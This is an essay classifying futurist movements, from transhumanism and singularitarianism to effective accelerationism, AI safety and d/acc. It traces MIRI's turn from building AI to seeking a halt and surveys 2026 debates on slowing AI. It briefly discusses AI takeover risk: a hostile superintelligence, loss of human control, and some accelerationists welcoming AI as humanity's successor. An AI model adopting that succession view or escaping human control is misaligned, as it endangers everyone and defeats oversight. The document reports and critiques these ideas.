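# How critics classify futurist movements, and where they place AI safety

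## The movements and what each believes

Futurist movements are groups of people who expect technology to remake human life and organise to hasten the change, steer it or prevent its dangers. The movements critics most often discuss together formed between the late 1980s and the early 2020s, mostly in California, in Oxford and on the internet. Critics sort them into camps, but AI safety is hard to classify. It is the research and policy field that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing severe harm, including loss of human control. Some writers group it with the enthusiasts for superhuman machines, others with the people who want nobody to build them. Either choice is understandable, since some of AI safety's founders began as enthusiasts.

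### Transhumanism, Extropianism and cosmism

Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to exceed human biological limits such as ageing and fixed intelligence. The biologist Julian Huxley used the word in 1957 but built no movement on it. The modern movement formed in California around Max More, a philosopher from Britain who set out a philosophy called transhumanism in a 1990 essay. In his later survey *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, More presents transhumanism as an heir of Enlightenment humanism that adds technology to the humanists' means of improving people, education and culture. More denies that progress is inevitable or that the future will be free of danger.

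More's branch, Extropianism, takes its name from "extropy", a metaphorical opposite of entropy. More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. A mid-1990s version of *The Extropian Principles* begins with "Boundless Expansion", which calls for an unlimited lifespan, the removal of political, cultural and biological limits, and expansion into the universe. The early Extropians leaned libertarian. According to Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), More later distanced himself from libertarianism and replaced the principle of "spontaneous order" with "open society". The institute's most important product was probably its email list, whose regulars included the economist Robin Hanson and the Swedish neuroscience student Anders Sandberg.

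In early 1998 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association for transhumanists of all political views. Bostrom's *Announcement* (1998) gave the association's aim as making transhumanism a mainstream academic discipline. *The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998) set out the beliefs that transhumanists shared; More, Morrow, Pearce and Bostrom were among its twenty-two authors. The association later renamed itself Humanity+, and the version of the Declaration that its board adopted in 2009 lists the reduction of existential risks among the "urgent priorities" that deserve heavy funding. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Read on its own, that clause could be mistaken for an AI safety organisation's.

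Cosmism has a longer history. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky and other Russian Cosmists introduced the term around 1900, according to The Kurzweil Library's notice (2010) of *A Cosmist Manifesto*, the book in which the AI researcher Ben Goertzel revived it. Goertzel (2010) defined cosmism as a practical philosophy of exploring, understanding and enjoying the cosmos, and advocated joy, growth and freedom for all beings. The book also lists ten convictions, adapted from a list by the futurist Giulio Prisco, including that humans will merge with technology, build sentient AI, copy minds into computers, roam the universe and eventually resurrect the dead by scientific means. Modern cosmism is more an extension of transhumanism than a departure from it. Goertzel released the book with Humanity+ Press, and its cover is by Natasha Vita-More, a leading transhumanist and More's wife.

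### Singularitarianism

A singularity is a supposed point at which technological change, usually driven by machine intelligence, becomes so fast that life changes in ways no one can predict. The usual account of how this would happen comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task could also design better machines than people can, since designing machines is an intellectual task, and that this would lead to an "intelligence explosion". The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted in 1993 that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence.

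Singularitarianism is the belief that a singularity is coming and that people should work to bring it about or make it go well. Mark Plus, an Extropian, coined "singularitarian" in 1991 for someone who believes in the concept of a singularity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI who was then twenty, changed the meaning in *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000) to someone who thinks the creation of greater-than-human intelligence is desirable "and who works to that end". Yudkowsky also required that the singularity be a natural event that people bring about by technology, and that it be for everyone. A person who hoped to be the first to move into a computer and leave the rest of humanity behind would not count as a singularitarian, though they might be seeking a singularity.

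The inventor Ray Kurzweil then brought the word "singularitarian" to its widest audience and used it more loosely. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he applied it to anyone who understands the singularity and has reflected on its implications for their own life. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Singularitarianism* traces these successive uses. Transhumanists never agreed whether a singularity would happen. Bostrom reported in 2005 that some thought it likely, while others expected no sudden change.

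### Rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists

The Rationalists are the community around the website LessWrong, concerned with clear reasoning and, from early on, with the danger of advanced AI. The community grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog that started in November 2006 with Hanson and Yudkowsky as its main authors. According to the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in March 2009, using his old posts as starting material. Its stated purpose was "refining the art of human rationality".

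Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where money and work do the most good. Its early members, many of them in Oxford, drew on the philosopher Peter Singer's argument that the well-off have a duty to help people in extreme poverty. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *What's Effective Altruism?* (2023) lists malnutrition and malaria as typical concerns. For a while, members' only name for themselves was the joking "super-hardcore do-gooder". Seventeen people involved in setting up the Centre for Effective Altruism voted for the present term on 3 December 2011, according to *The Definition of Effective Altruism* by the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill.

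In October 2017, MacAskill also proposed the word "longtermism" for the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of the present. People who already held the view had been using phrases such as "people interested in x-risk reduction", where x-risk is short for existential risk. The argument for longtermism relies on expected value, by which a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning £300 is worth £3. If humanity has only a 0.1% chance of lasting another billion years, that chance alone contributes a million years to its expected future, and with them a vast number of expected people. Even a small cut in the risk of extinction may therefore be worth a great deal.

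These movements shared people and office space as well as ideas. Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford from 2005 until it closed in April 2024. Its staff included Sandberg, from the Extropian email list, and Toby Ord, a founder of effective altruism. The institute shared an office with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

### Progress studies, techno-optimism and effective accelerationism

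The newer movements focus on economic growth and technical invention. Progress studies is the study of why material and scientific progress happens and how to speed it up. Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, and the economist Tyler Cowen named it in an essay in *The Atlantic* in July 2019. They wanted scholars to compare the institutions, funding methods and cultures behind unusually inventive times and places, and to recommend what works.

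Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, started among a few mostly pseudonymous Twitter users in 2022. Its best-known founder is the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who posted as "Beff Jezos". The founders described life and intelligence as products of thermodynamics, processes that capture and use ever more energy, and concluded that people should speed them along. Its supporters want AI developed as fast as possible and oppose slowing it for safety. The name is a play on effective altruism.

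Techno-optimism is the view that technology does far more good than harm, and that getting more of it sooner is the main way to make life better. The attitude is old, but it became a label that people rallied around in October 2023, when the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which lists "Beff Jezos" among its "patron saints".

### AI safety and AI ethics

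AI safety is a field of work with no manifesto. Its members include engineers at AI companies, academics, staff of government institutes and campaigners for a halt to AI development. Many came to it through the Rationalists or effective altruism, but the work does not require allegiance to either, or a belief in longtermism. A person who thinks superhuman AI is more likely than not within ten years, and gives it a 5% chance of killing everyone, has enough reason to worry for the sake of people alive today.

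AI ethics is a field of research and advocacy concerned with the present harms of AI, such as bias, surveillance and exploitation. In *Gender Shades* (2018), one of the field's landmark papers, the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 35% of darker-skinned women and under 1% of lighter-skinned men. Researchers in the field mostly study systems already in use, and few came from the futurist movements.

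### The Singularity Institute changes its purpose

One organisation has been part of several of these movements while staying close to its founder, Yudkowsky. He and two supporters, Brian and Sabine Atkins, set up the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000. Its successor, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the original goal as "accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI". MIRI now asks the world to stop AI development until someone has solved the alignment problem, which is how to make the goals of smarter-than-human AI compatible with human values.

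The turn was slower than that contrast suggests. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a volunteer chronology, quotes the mission from the institute's early tax forms: "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence." "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's term for an AI that would be good for people, and he wrote a book-length work on the idea, *Creating Friendly AI*, in 2001. Goertzel, who later became a cosmist, and the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler both praised it. So the institute had safety in view almost from the start, but it did not yet fear AI.

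Yudkowsky dates his fear of AI to late 2002. In the essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he recalls that he had long accepted that nanotechnology might wipe out humanity, but assumed that if humanity survived, a singularity would follow and would be too intelligent to go wrong. Even after he took up Friendly AI, he did not seriously believe that he could fail at it. Then he saw what his 1997 designs would have done if anyone had built them, and realized that "Nature was allowed to kill me". From then on he held that nobody should proceed without positive knowledge that it was safe. The essay is his own account of his change of mind, written six years later, but it is consistent with MIRI's chronology, which puts the pivot to alignment between 2000 and 2003.

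The institute's public work changed later still. From 2006 to 2012 it ran the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that Yudkowsky started with Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. Goertzel became its director of research in 2007, and in 2008 the institute helped fund OpenCog, his project to build a general AI. It also recruited from the new Rationalist community, and in its 2009 report it called LessWrong a key venue for doing so. The mission on its tax forms did not mention improving "the probability of humanity surviving future technological advances" until 2010. At the end of 2012 the institute handed the summit over to Singularity University, a training company that Kurzweil had helped found, and in January 2013 it took its present name and turned to mathematical research. Its 2013 mission still included a clause, quoted by Timelines, about implementing a smarter-than-human intelligence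 "as necessary".

Effective altruists then helped fund the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It had received more than $14.7 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy by July 2022, according to the EA Forum's entry on the institute. The institute's leaders turned pessimistic in 2020, and by July 2022 they had given up hope that their research would succeed in time. From 2023 they put much of their effort into warning the public. Yudkowsky and the institute's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025.

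### Forecast, value, programme and identity

In almost any of those years, a critic could find support for calling the institute singularitarian or for calling it the opposite. Classification is difficult because a movement may hold four different kinds of thing. A forecast is a claim about what will or could happen. A value is a judgement about what is worth wanting. A political programme is a set of things that members want done, and an identity is a name that people accept for themselves, along with the people they associate with under that name.

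Movements mix forecasts, values, programmes and identities, often in one sentence. In a 1998 email, Bostrom defined transhumanism as the philosophy that we "can and should use technology to overcome our biological limitations" (*Transhumanist Declaration*). "Can" is a forecast and "should" is a value. An opponent of human enhancement may accept the forecast entirely, and fear enhancement for that reason. Goertzel's ten convictions are a programme, though they look like forecasts because nearly all of them use the word "will". Goertzel prints a note from Prisco explaining that "will" expresses intention, not inevitability. The word "singularitarian" has also been used in different senses. Mark Plus used it for people who shared a forecast, Yudkowsky for people who shared a programme, and Kurzweil for people who saw their own lives differently because of the forecast, which is close to an identity.

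Laid out this way, the movements differ in which parts they have at all:

| Movement | Forecast | Value | Programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | Technology can lift biological limits | Freedom to exceed them | Develop enhancements, make them safe and available |
| Extropianism | As above, with strong confidence in growth | Expansion without limit | Self-improvement, little central control |
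| Cosmism | Minds will merge with machines and fill the universe | Joy, growth and freedom for all beings | Build the technologies that allow it |
| Singularitarianism | Superhuman intelligence is coming | A singularity that benefits everyone | Bring it about, or make it go well |
| Rationalists | None required; many expect dangerous AI | True beliefs and effective action | Train reasoning, study AI risk |
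| Effective altruism | None required | The most good per unit of money or work | Move funds and careers to the best causes |
| Longtermism | The future may hold vastly more people than the present | Their lives count | Reduce existential risk |
| Progress studies | Institutions can speed or slow progress | Material and scientific progress | Study and reform those institutions |
| Techno-optimism and e/acc | More technology brings more welfare | Growth and abundance | Build faster, resist restraints |
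| AI safety | Advanced AI could cause severe harm | Avoiding that harm | Technical research, regulation; for some, a halt |
| AI ethics | None required | Fairness, accountability | Audits, legal limits, redress |

The entries are simplified, and many members would change their own movement's row. Still, forecasts offer little basis for classifying effective altruism or AI ethics, because members of either can disagree about the future and keep their commitments.

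Separating forecasts, values and programmes also makes the Singularity Institute's history easier to follow. For over two decades, it has predicted that smarter-than-human AI would arrive and would matter more than anything else. Its values have changed little, since it now demands a halt to AI development only until the alignment problem is solved, which leaves room for its old hope. But its programme reversed because Yudkowsky, who had expected a superhuman AI built without solving that problem to turn out well, came to expect a catastrophe. The institute of 2000 and the institute of today therefore share a belief in a coming superintelligence but have opposing programmes.

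### What a classification consists of, and how it fails

Classifying these movements means comparing people or organisations by some criterion and grouping them accordingly. The evidence may be manifestos, funding records, biographies, surveys or the names that people give themselves, and the criterion determines which of it is relevant.

A light-hearted guide in the magazine New Humanist from the early 2010s lists five groups: singularitarians, bio-artists, transhumanists, cryonicists (who pay to have their bodies preserved at low temperature for later revival) and sceptics. It gives each group a mission and a quotation, and names at least one leader for all but the sceptics. It presents More, the founder of modern transhumanism, as leader of the cryonicists, though it mentions his key role in transhumanism, and Vita-More as leader of the transhumanists. The groups are defined by different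 criteria, with a forecast for the singularitarians, an artistic practice for the bio-artists and a purchase for the cryonicists. One person can therefore belong to several at once, and the overlap is not a factual error in the guide. Transhumanists also combine labels when they describe themselves. *Brief Comparison of Cosmism and Transfigurism* (Cannon, 2010) lists anarchist, Buddhist, Extropian, libertarian, Mormon, Singularitarian and Cosmist among the names they add to their own, and Cannon is a Mormon transhumanist.

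Overlap between groups does limited harm if you can infer something else about people from their membership, but from some groups you can infer very little. The science writer John Horgan interviewed Yudkowsky in 2008 on the assumption that he was a disciple of Kurzweil, and admits in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* that it went badly. The assumption was reasonable, because both men talked about a singularity and they had started a conference together. But Kurzweil extrapolated exponential trends to a date, 2045, and expected humans to merge with their machines, whereas Yudkowsky thought that everything depended on whether the first self-improving AI was friendly. The label "singularitarian" fit both men, so you could not infer from it that Kurzweil was optimistic and Yudkowsky was alarmed.

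According to Thomas (2024), in *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism*, Kurzweil and Aubrey de Grey, a well-known advocate of longer lifespans, both reject the label "transhumanist"; Bostrom, who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, has grown ambivalent about it. By contrast, one self-described singularitarian has the word on his business card (Transpolitica, *The Singularitarian Stance*). A critic who classifies people by self-description would leave Kurzweil out of transhumanism, a movement he did much to shape. Thomas instead counts as transhumanist anyone who advocates radical technological enhancement of human beings, whatever they call themselves. This definition includes Kurzweil, but it makes membership depend on the critic's reading of what a person has written, which that person may dispute.

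## How the movements divide among themselves

Members of these movements also classify one another, usually during arguments. Most of their distinctions separate people who want similar things but disagree about a forecast or a programme, and several divide groups that outsiders treat as one camp.

### Three schools of singularity thought

By 2007 people were using "singularity" for so many different ideas that Yudkowsky (2007) complained of "Singularity paste". He divided believers into three schools and gave each a fairly modest core claim and a strong claim.

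The Accelerating Change school, whose best-known member is Kurzweil, argues that people intuitively expect too little change. They expect about as much as they have seen in their own lifetimes, but technological change feeds on itself and speeds up. In its strong form, the school claims that change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can predict with fair precision when a technology such as AI will arrive.

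Vinge's Event Horizon school argues that the future will differ in kind from the past once technology improves on human brains, through implants or AI. Humans have been the most intelligent minds on Earth for a hundred thousand years, and all technology has come from their brains. The strong form of the thesis is that nobody can predict anything about that future, because you would have to be at least as intelligent as a superhuman mind to know what it would do. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, since you would have to play at its level to know where it would move.

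Yudkowsky put himself in the Intelligence Explosion school. Its core claim is Good's feedback loop, extended from machines to technologically improved human brains. The strong claim is that the loop behaves like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement triggering on average more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average is 0.9, one improvement leads to 0.9 more, then 0.81, and so on, for a total of ten. If it is 1.1, the series has no finite sum, and the fiftieth round alone brings over a hundred improvements. Growth would then continue until it met physical limits.

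Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support one another but the strong claims conflict. Someone who extends today's curve of computing power to 2099, well past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, is predicting something that nobody can predict if the strong Event Horizon thesis is true. They are also assuming that progress will keep its old pace after machines far faster than neurons take over research, which no believer in an intelligence explosion would accept.

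Much of AI safety depends on rejecting the strong Event Horizon thesis, which holds that people can know nothing about a superhuman mind. If that were true, they could not design a safe one and would have no grounds for expecting a dangerous one. Partial knowledge is possible in chess, where a weak player who cannot predict Deep Blue's moves can still predict that it will win.

The longest-running argument is about how sudden an intelligence explosion would be. Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky on the subject in 2008, expects gradual change spread across the economy. Yudkowsky expected a sudden jump in one place, as an AI rewrote itself, though he now thinks that ordinary improvement by human engineers might produce a large enough leap first. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper from the research group Forethought, refines the idea by distinguishing three loops, in which AI improves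 its own software, the design of chips and the production of chips. The software loop has the shortest delays because it only requires training new models, while the production loop requires new factories. An explosion might need software alone, software and chip design together, or all three, so a weak software loop would not rule one out. Kurzweil's 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer* still gives 2045 as the date of the singularity.

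### Libertarians and technoprogressives

In *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, James Hughes (2012) argues that so many singularitarians are libertarians because they believe progress is inevitable. If technology advances whatever governments do, nobody needs collective action to reach the future. Hughes took part in the quarrel he describes. In 2005 he and Bostrom founded the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which became the main organisation of transhumanism's left wing.

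According to Hughes, the Extropians leaned towards anarcho-capitalism, the view that markets could replace the state. They expected technology to make governments irrelevant and blamed regulation for the slow progress of science and medicine. The left wing first called itself "democratic transhumanist" and later "technoprogressive". The two sides argued about whether new technologies needed public research money and safety rules, and whether fair access to enhancement required universal health care.

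On access, libertarians argue that innovation makes things cheap. Hughes finds this argument in *Abundance* (2012) by Peter Diamandis and Steven Kotler, who expected the benefits of technology to reach the poor quickly. A hostile blog post, *James Hughes Flogs for Robot Cult* (2009), quotes his own answer at length. Hughes argued that automation can free people from labour, but that only collective action will get them to that point and make sure that it liberates them. He added that many technoprogressives supported a basic income.

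Technoprogressive views had considerable support in the World Transhumanist Association. Hughes surveyed its members in 2003, 2005 and 2007, and the association published the results. Left-wing members outnumbered libertarians and conservatives by two to one, and 16% called themselves technoprogressive in 2007. The left nonetheless lost control. According to Hughes, who was on the losing side, libertarians and singularitarians campaigned in 2009 to take over the board and pushed the left out in favour of allies such as Patri Friedman, who promotes floating city-states. He says Thiel's money then helped them dominate the movement.

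Transhumanists also disagreed about catastrophic risk. In April 2000 Bill Joy, the chief technologist of Sun Microsystems, called in *Wired* for a worldwide ban on research into self-replicating technologies, in which he included AI. Transhumanists debated whether anyone could enforce such a ban, and Bostrom began to write about human extinction. Hughes thought that concern about catastrophic risk led many transhumanists to take regulation seriously. He accused the others of denying the danger or trusting in magical technical fixes. He included the Singularity Institute in this group because it relied on a few programmers to write "friendliness code" into the first superintelligence.

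That was a reasonable description of the institute in 2012, but it does not fit the institute's present campaign for a worldwide halt, which would require more collective action than most technoprogressives ever proposed. A critic who used Hughes's political division to classify AI safety would have had to move the field's oldest organisation from one side to the other within about a decade.

### The case for speed

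Andreessen revived the libertarian side of the argument in 2023 for a far larger audience. He wrote that a basic income, which Hughes had wanted to accompany automation, would turn people "into zoo animals to be farmed by the state".

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) traces economic growth to population, natural resources and technology. He argues that only technology can sustain growth, because populations in developed countries are shrinking and resources are limited. In his view, free markets develop technology best because the relevant knowledge is scattered among buyers and sellers, and no planner can collect it. He adds that the benefits spread, citing the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that the creators of a technology keep only about 2% of the value it produces. He describes AI as a "universal problem solver" that could prevent deaths from disease, car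 crashes and friendly fire. He concludes that slowing AI down will cost lives, and he calls deaths that a blocked AI would have averted "a form of murder".

In a section of his manifesto called "The Enemy", Andreessen says that his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people. He lists "existential risk", "sustainability", "social responsibility", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management", among others, as names for a sixty-year campaign against technology. He also lists socialism, bureaucracy, monopolies, credentialed experts and the Precautionary Principle, which is roughly the rule that new technology should wait until someone shows it to be safe. The list covers both AI safety and AI ethics, although members of the two movements seldom regard one another as allies. Andreessen's best example is nuclear power. He blames the Precautionary Principle for stopping its spread, and the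 coal that countries burned instead has killed a great many people.

The murder argument includes the deaths that delay would cause but leaves out any deaths that AI might cause. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of a world population of some eight billion. On the very generous assumption that advanced AI would end all death on the day it arrived, a year's delay would mean 60 million deaths. The delay would still save lives on balance if it cut the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.75 percentage points. Anyone making the case for speed therefore has to argue that the danger is tiny or that delay would not reduce it. Andreessen argues neither, and promises only to explain to worried people that their fears "are unwarranted".

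Other self-described techno-optimists were divided about the manifesto. The economics writer Noah Smith endorsed it in *Thoughts on techno-optimism*, welcoming its "extropian enthusiasm" after the gloomy 2010s, though he preferred to restate the idea in his own words. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has founded two AI companies, did not want people who see risks to be treated as enemies. In *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?*, he says that being optimistic means working on the risks so that the good outcome can happen. Andreessen's firm was still promoting the manifesto on 1 January 2026, when it re-posted a 2023 podcast episode about it, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, under the heading "Perennial".

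Effective accelerationism argues for a similar programme on stranger grounds. When "Beff Jezos" announced it on Twitter in May 2022, several users asked what it was, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. The founders gave their fullest early answer in a set of points, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They base their thermodynamic argument on "dissipative adaptation", the physicist Jeremy England's name for the tendency of matter in a flow of energy to rearrange itself to capture more of that energy. From this they infer that the universe favours futures with more life and more intelligence. They also count capitalism as a form of intelligence, because competition moves resources towards the companies that are useful to civilisation.

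The founders then use biology to argue against regulation. The statistician Ronald Fisher proved that the average fitness of a population rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members. The founders argue that regulators reduce variety and rely on crude models of a chaotic system that nobody can fully observe. They think it would be better to discover through the market what a new technology is good for.

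The notes offer several replies to "AGI alarmists", people who fear artificial general intelligence. One is that more intelligent systems will prevail because they are better at finding resources. Another is that nobody need fear a future of unconscious "zombie" machines, since conscious minds will outcompete them. A third is that insisting on the human form will one day look as parochial as believing that the sun goes round the Earth. Here e/acc differs from transhumanism, which aims to improve human beings. The founders say they have "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and some call themselves post-humanists.

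None of this would reassure an AI safety researcher, who fears precisely that the more intelligent system will prevail. The reply about zombies addresses whether humanity's successors would be conscious, but not whether humans would survive them. A reader commenting under the notes attacked the appeal to physics with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer on the grounds that the universe wants her nutrients back in the ecosystem. Even if nature does tend in some direction, people may have good reason to resist it.

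The argument from variety is better, and it does not need the physics. Selection improves a population when some members fail and others carry on, which is a good reason to let many companies try many products, but not to accept a risk that everyone runs at once, where a failure would leave nobody to learn from it.

Supporters of e/acc do not all share the founders' views. *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, a sympathetic essay by a writer keen on expansion into space, accepts the movement's aims but expects that explaining life and consciousness will take new physics. On LessWrong, a participant in *What is up with e/acc* described most supporters as apolitical people who like technology, consider a rogue AI vanishingly unlikely and see a ban on AI as no different from a ban on penicillin. Another participant replied that many, "Beff" at least, were more openly interested in AI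 as humanity's successor. A commenter in another thread, *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, traced the dispute to whether markets can be trusted to keep AI in line with what people want. Forum comments are weak evidence about a movement, but both the faith in markets and the talk of succession also appear in the notes. So the label covers people with opposite values, since some expect AI to serve humanity and others would not mind if it took humanity's place.

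### Defence first

A month after Andreessen's manifesto, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, answered both sides in *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023). He expects radically transformative technology to make the future far brighter than the present, but he thinks its direction matters as well as its speed. Some technologies improve the world much more reliably than others, and some reduce the damage that other technologies do. Companies that maximise profit will not find the right ones automatically, he argues, so people have to choose them deliberately.

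Buterin drew the disagreement as three pictures. Opponents of technology see safety behind them and dystopia ahead, while accelerationists see danger behind and utopia ahead. His own picture has danger behind and several paths ahead, some leading to good places and some to bad ones.

Buterin named his programme "d/acc". The "d" stands for "defensive", and also for "decentralised" and "differential". Its supporters want to speed up technologies that help people protect themselves, such as vaccines, clean indoor air and software that is hard to break into, so that the world is sturdier when more dangerous inventions arrive. Decentralisation matters to Buterin because he distrusts plans to concentrate power. The cryptocurrency news site Unchained quotes him complaining that accelerationists and their opponents have too many plans for "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power".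 Unchained's writer goes further and treats the two sides as branches of one ideology. Buterin consulted widely, and the people he thanks for comments include Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Sriram Krishnan, then a partner at Andreessen's firm.

Defensive technology is most useful against dangerous people, such as a terrorist with an engineered virus or a criminal with a hacking tool. It is less clear that it could stop a hostile superintelligence, which might find attacks that no defender had thought of. In January 2025 Buterin proposed additional measures for AI itself. According to ChainCatcher's summary, *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc: one year later"* (2025), he would first make users, deployers and developers of AI legally liable for harm. If that was not enough, he wanted a worldwide "soft pause", using a mechanism built into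 industrial hardware that could cut the available computing power by 90–99%. Classifying Buterin by the word "acceleration" in his slogan would therefore miss that he proposed a way to stop most AI training on Earth.

By late 2026 Buterin was arguing mainly with people in AI safety. The Rationalist blogger Scott Alexander had discussed a "Plan C", in which safety-minded laboratories would take the lead over less trusted rivals and then push for a worldwide halt. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reported Buterin's objection that a closed race would leave decisions about superintelligence to very few people and could make even the safety-minded laboratories distrust one another. A few days later EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) listed his alternatives, which included open access to models, defences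 in many hands, cryptographic checks and international oversight. Open access carries a risk that Plan C tries to avoid, because malicious users can download the models too. Hughes and the Extropians had also argued about who should control a transformative technology. Buterin shares the Extropians' distrust of central power and Hughes's belief that markets alone will not deliver a good result.

### Is safety part of progress?

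Members of progress studies disagree about whether safety work is part of progress or gets in its way. Jason Crawford, who founded the organisation The Roots of Progress, counts safety as one of the achievements of progress. He has written about American factories, which maimed and killed many workers in the nineteenth century. In the 1910s, states began to pass laws that made employers pay for injuries regardless of fault, which gave them a reason to fit guards to machines and hire safety engineers. Output continued to grow. On this view, making a technology safer is a way of improving it, and it takes deliberate work.

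Other members answer that precaution has in practice become a bias towards inaction, whatever the costs and benefits. In 2023 Cowen, who helped to name the field, made a related argument for going ahead with AI. He said that nobody can foresee the effects of so large an invention, so a long chain of reasoning towards doom deserves little weight, and that rival countries would carry on if America stopped.

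Some writers want both rapid AI development and a great deal of safety research. *Techno-Optimism with Seat Belts*, an article in the student newspaper *The Stanford Review*, follows Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who thinks AI could become "the most powerful weapon man has ever created". Aschenbrenner proposed a crash programme of research into controlling AI, modelled on the American effort to develop COVID-19 vaccines, and rejected an indefinite moratorium.

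The factory example helps Crawford's case, but it has a limit that matters for AI. Employers and legislators learned from thousands of accidents, each of which left the rest of society intact. People who value progress equally may disagree about whether AI's failures will be like that. Those who expect them to be can welcome safety work and still oppose a pause, but those who think society might not survive the first serious failure cannot rely on learning from it.

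### What a techno-optimist has to show

Andreessen, Smith, Marcus and Buterin all speak up for techno-optimism, with programmes that clash. The philosopher John Danaher had asked in 2022 what anyone would need to establish in order to defend it. Danaher, in *Techno-Optimism*, defines it as the stance that good outweighs bad, or will do so, and that technology is a key reason. He finds four premises in any full argument for it:

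1. The present or future facts are probably such and such.
2. These are the right values by which to judge them.
3. Judged by those values, the good probably prevails over the bad.
4. Technology probably plays a key role in making that so.

The strongest version of the view holds that the good is certain to prevail by a wide margin and that technology is both necessary and sufficient for this. The weakest holds that the good may prevail by a small margin, with technology as one important cause.

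Danaher takes up five criticisms. The first is that people disagree about values, so more income or longer life may not impress everyone. He suggests replying by showing improvement on many values at once. The second is that people get used to improvements and want more. He thinks this mostly affects their satisfaction, since a life of 150 years is still longer than one of 70. The third is that growth uses up finite resources. Optimists point to products such as the aluminium drinks can, which weighed 85 grams in the 1950s and 12.75 grams by 2011. Critics answer that total consumption has often risen anyway.

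The last two criticisms do more damage to techno-optimism. The first is that technology is not enough by itself. Danaher concedes this, because a society also needs institutions that pick out the good inventions. Markets favour what is profitable and democracies favour what is popular, but neither selects directly for what makes the good prevail. Buterin later made the same objection to using profit as a guide. The second criticism is that nobody can predict technology far ahead, so confidence in a good future looks like faith. Danaher calls this criticism unassailable in a sense, and gives up the strong form of techno-optimism.

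Danaher keeps an optimism about human agency. He holds that a good future is at least possible, that whether it comes about depends partly on what people do together, and that people who believe this are more likely to do what is needed. He supports the last claim with psychological studies, including studies of patients with HIV or breast cancer, in which those who believed they could influence their condition tended to do better. He extends these findings about individuals to whole societies without comparable evidence. The extension is weakest for dangerous technologies, where hope may also encourage a company to skip a test.

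Andreessen's view is close to the strong form in this scheme. He writes that more technology can solve any material problem, though he would add free markets. Buterin's view is close to Danaher's modest form, and so is the outlook of an AI safety researcher who works on alignment because the work might succeed.

The philosopher Peter Königs thinks that Danaher's definition is too strict, and that a techno-optimist need only believe that technology makes the world better, not that it makes the world good. A researcher in AI safety who is grateful for electricity and vaccines but expects superintelligence to kill everyone is not an optimist about the future in Danaher's sense, because she does not believe that the good will prevail. She might still be an optimist by Königs's definition, at least about technology up to now. Danaher also argues, against the philosopher Stefan Lorenz Sorgner,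 that transhumanism needs optimism and even utopianism to be a compelling worldview.

### Should the training of more capable AI be slowed?

This became a practical question on 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on the leading laboratories to deliberately slow the improvement of their models. Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly signed on, that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did so more cautiously, and that the White House pushed back. Goertzel, who was once director of research at Yudkowsky's institute, considers the proposal dubious and calls the thesis of Yudkowsky's book "extremely incorrect".

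Amodei wrote a sequel on 30 November, and the next day Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, criticised it for not going far enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes Amodei's opinion that a pause would be "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei's reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits and that it can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if he no longer believed it could be built safely. Lifland expects that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower work, much longer than America's lead over China, so slowing down at home would not be enough. He wants America to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to convince China that the offer is serious, and then to negotiate. He thinks America should resume only if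 negotiations failed and China seemed set on racing regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing.

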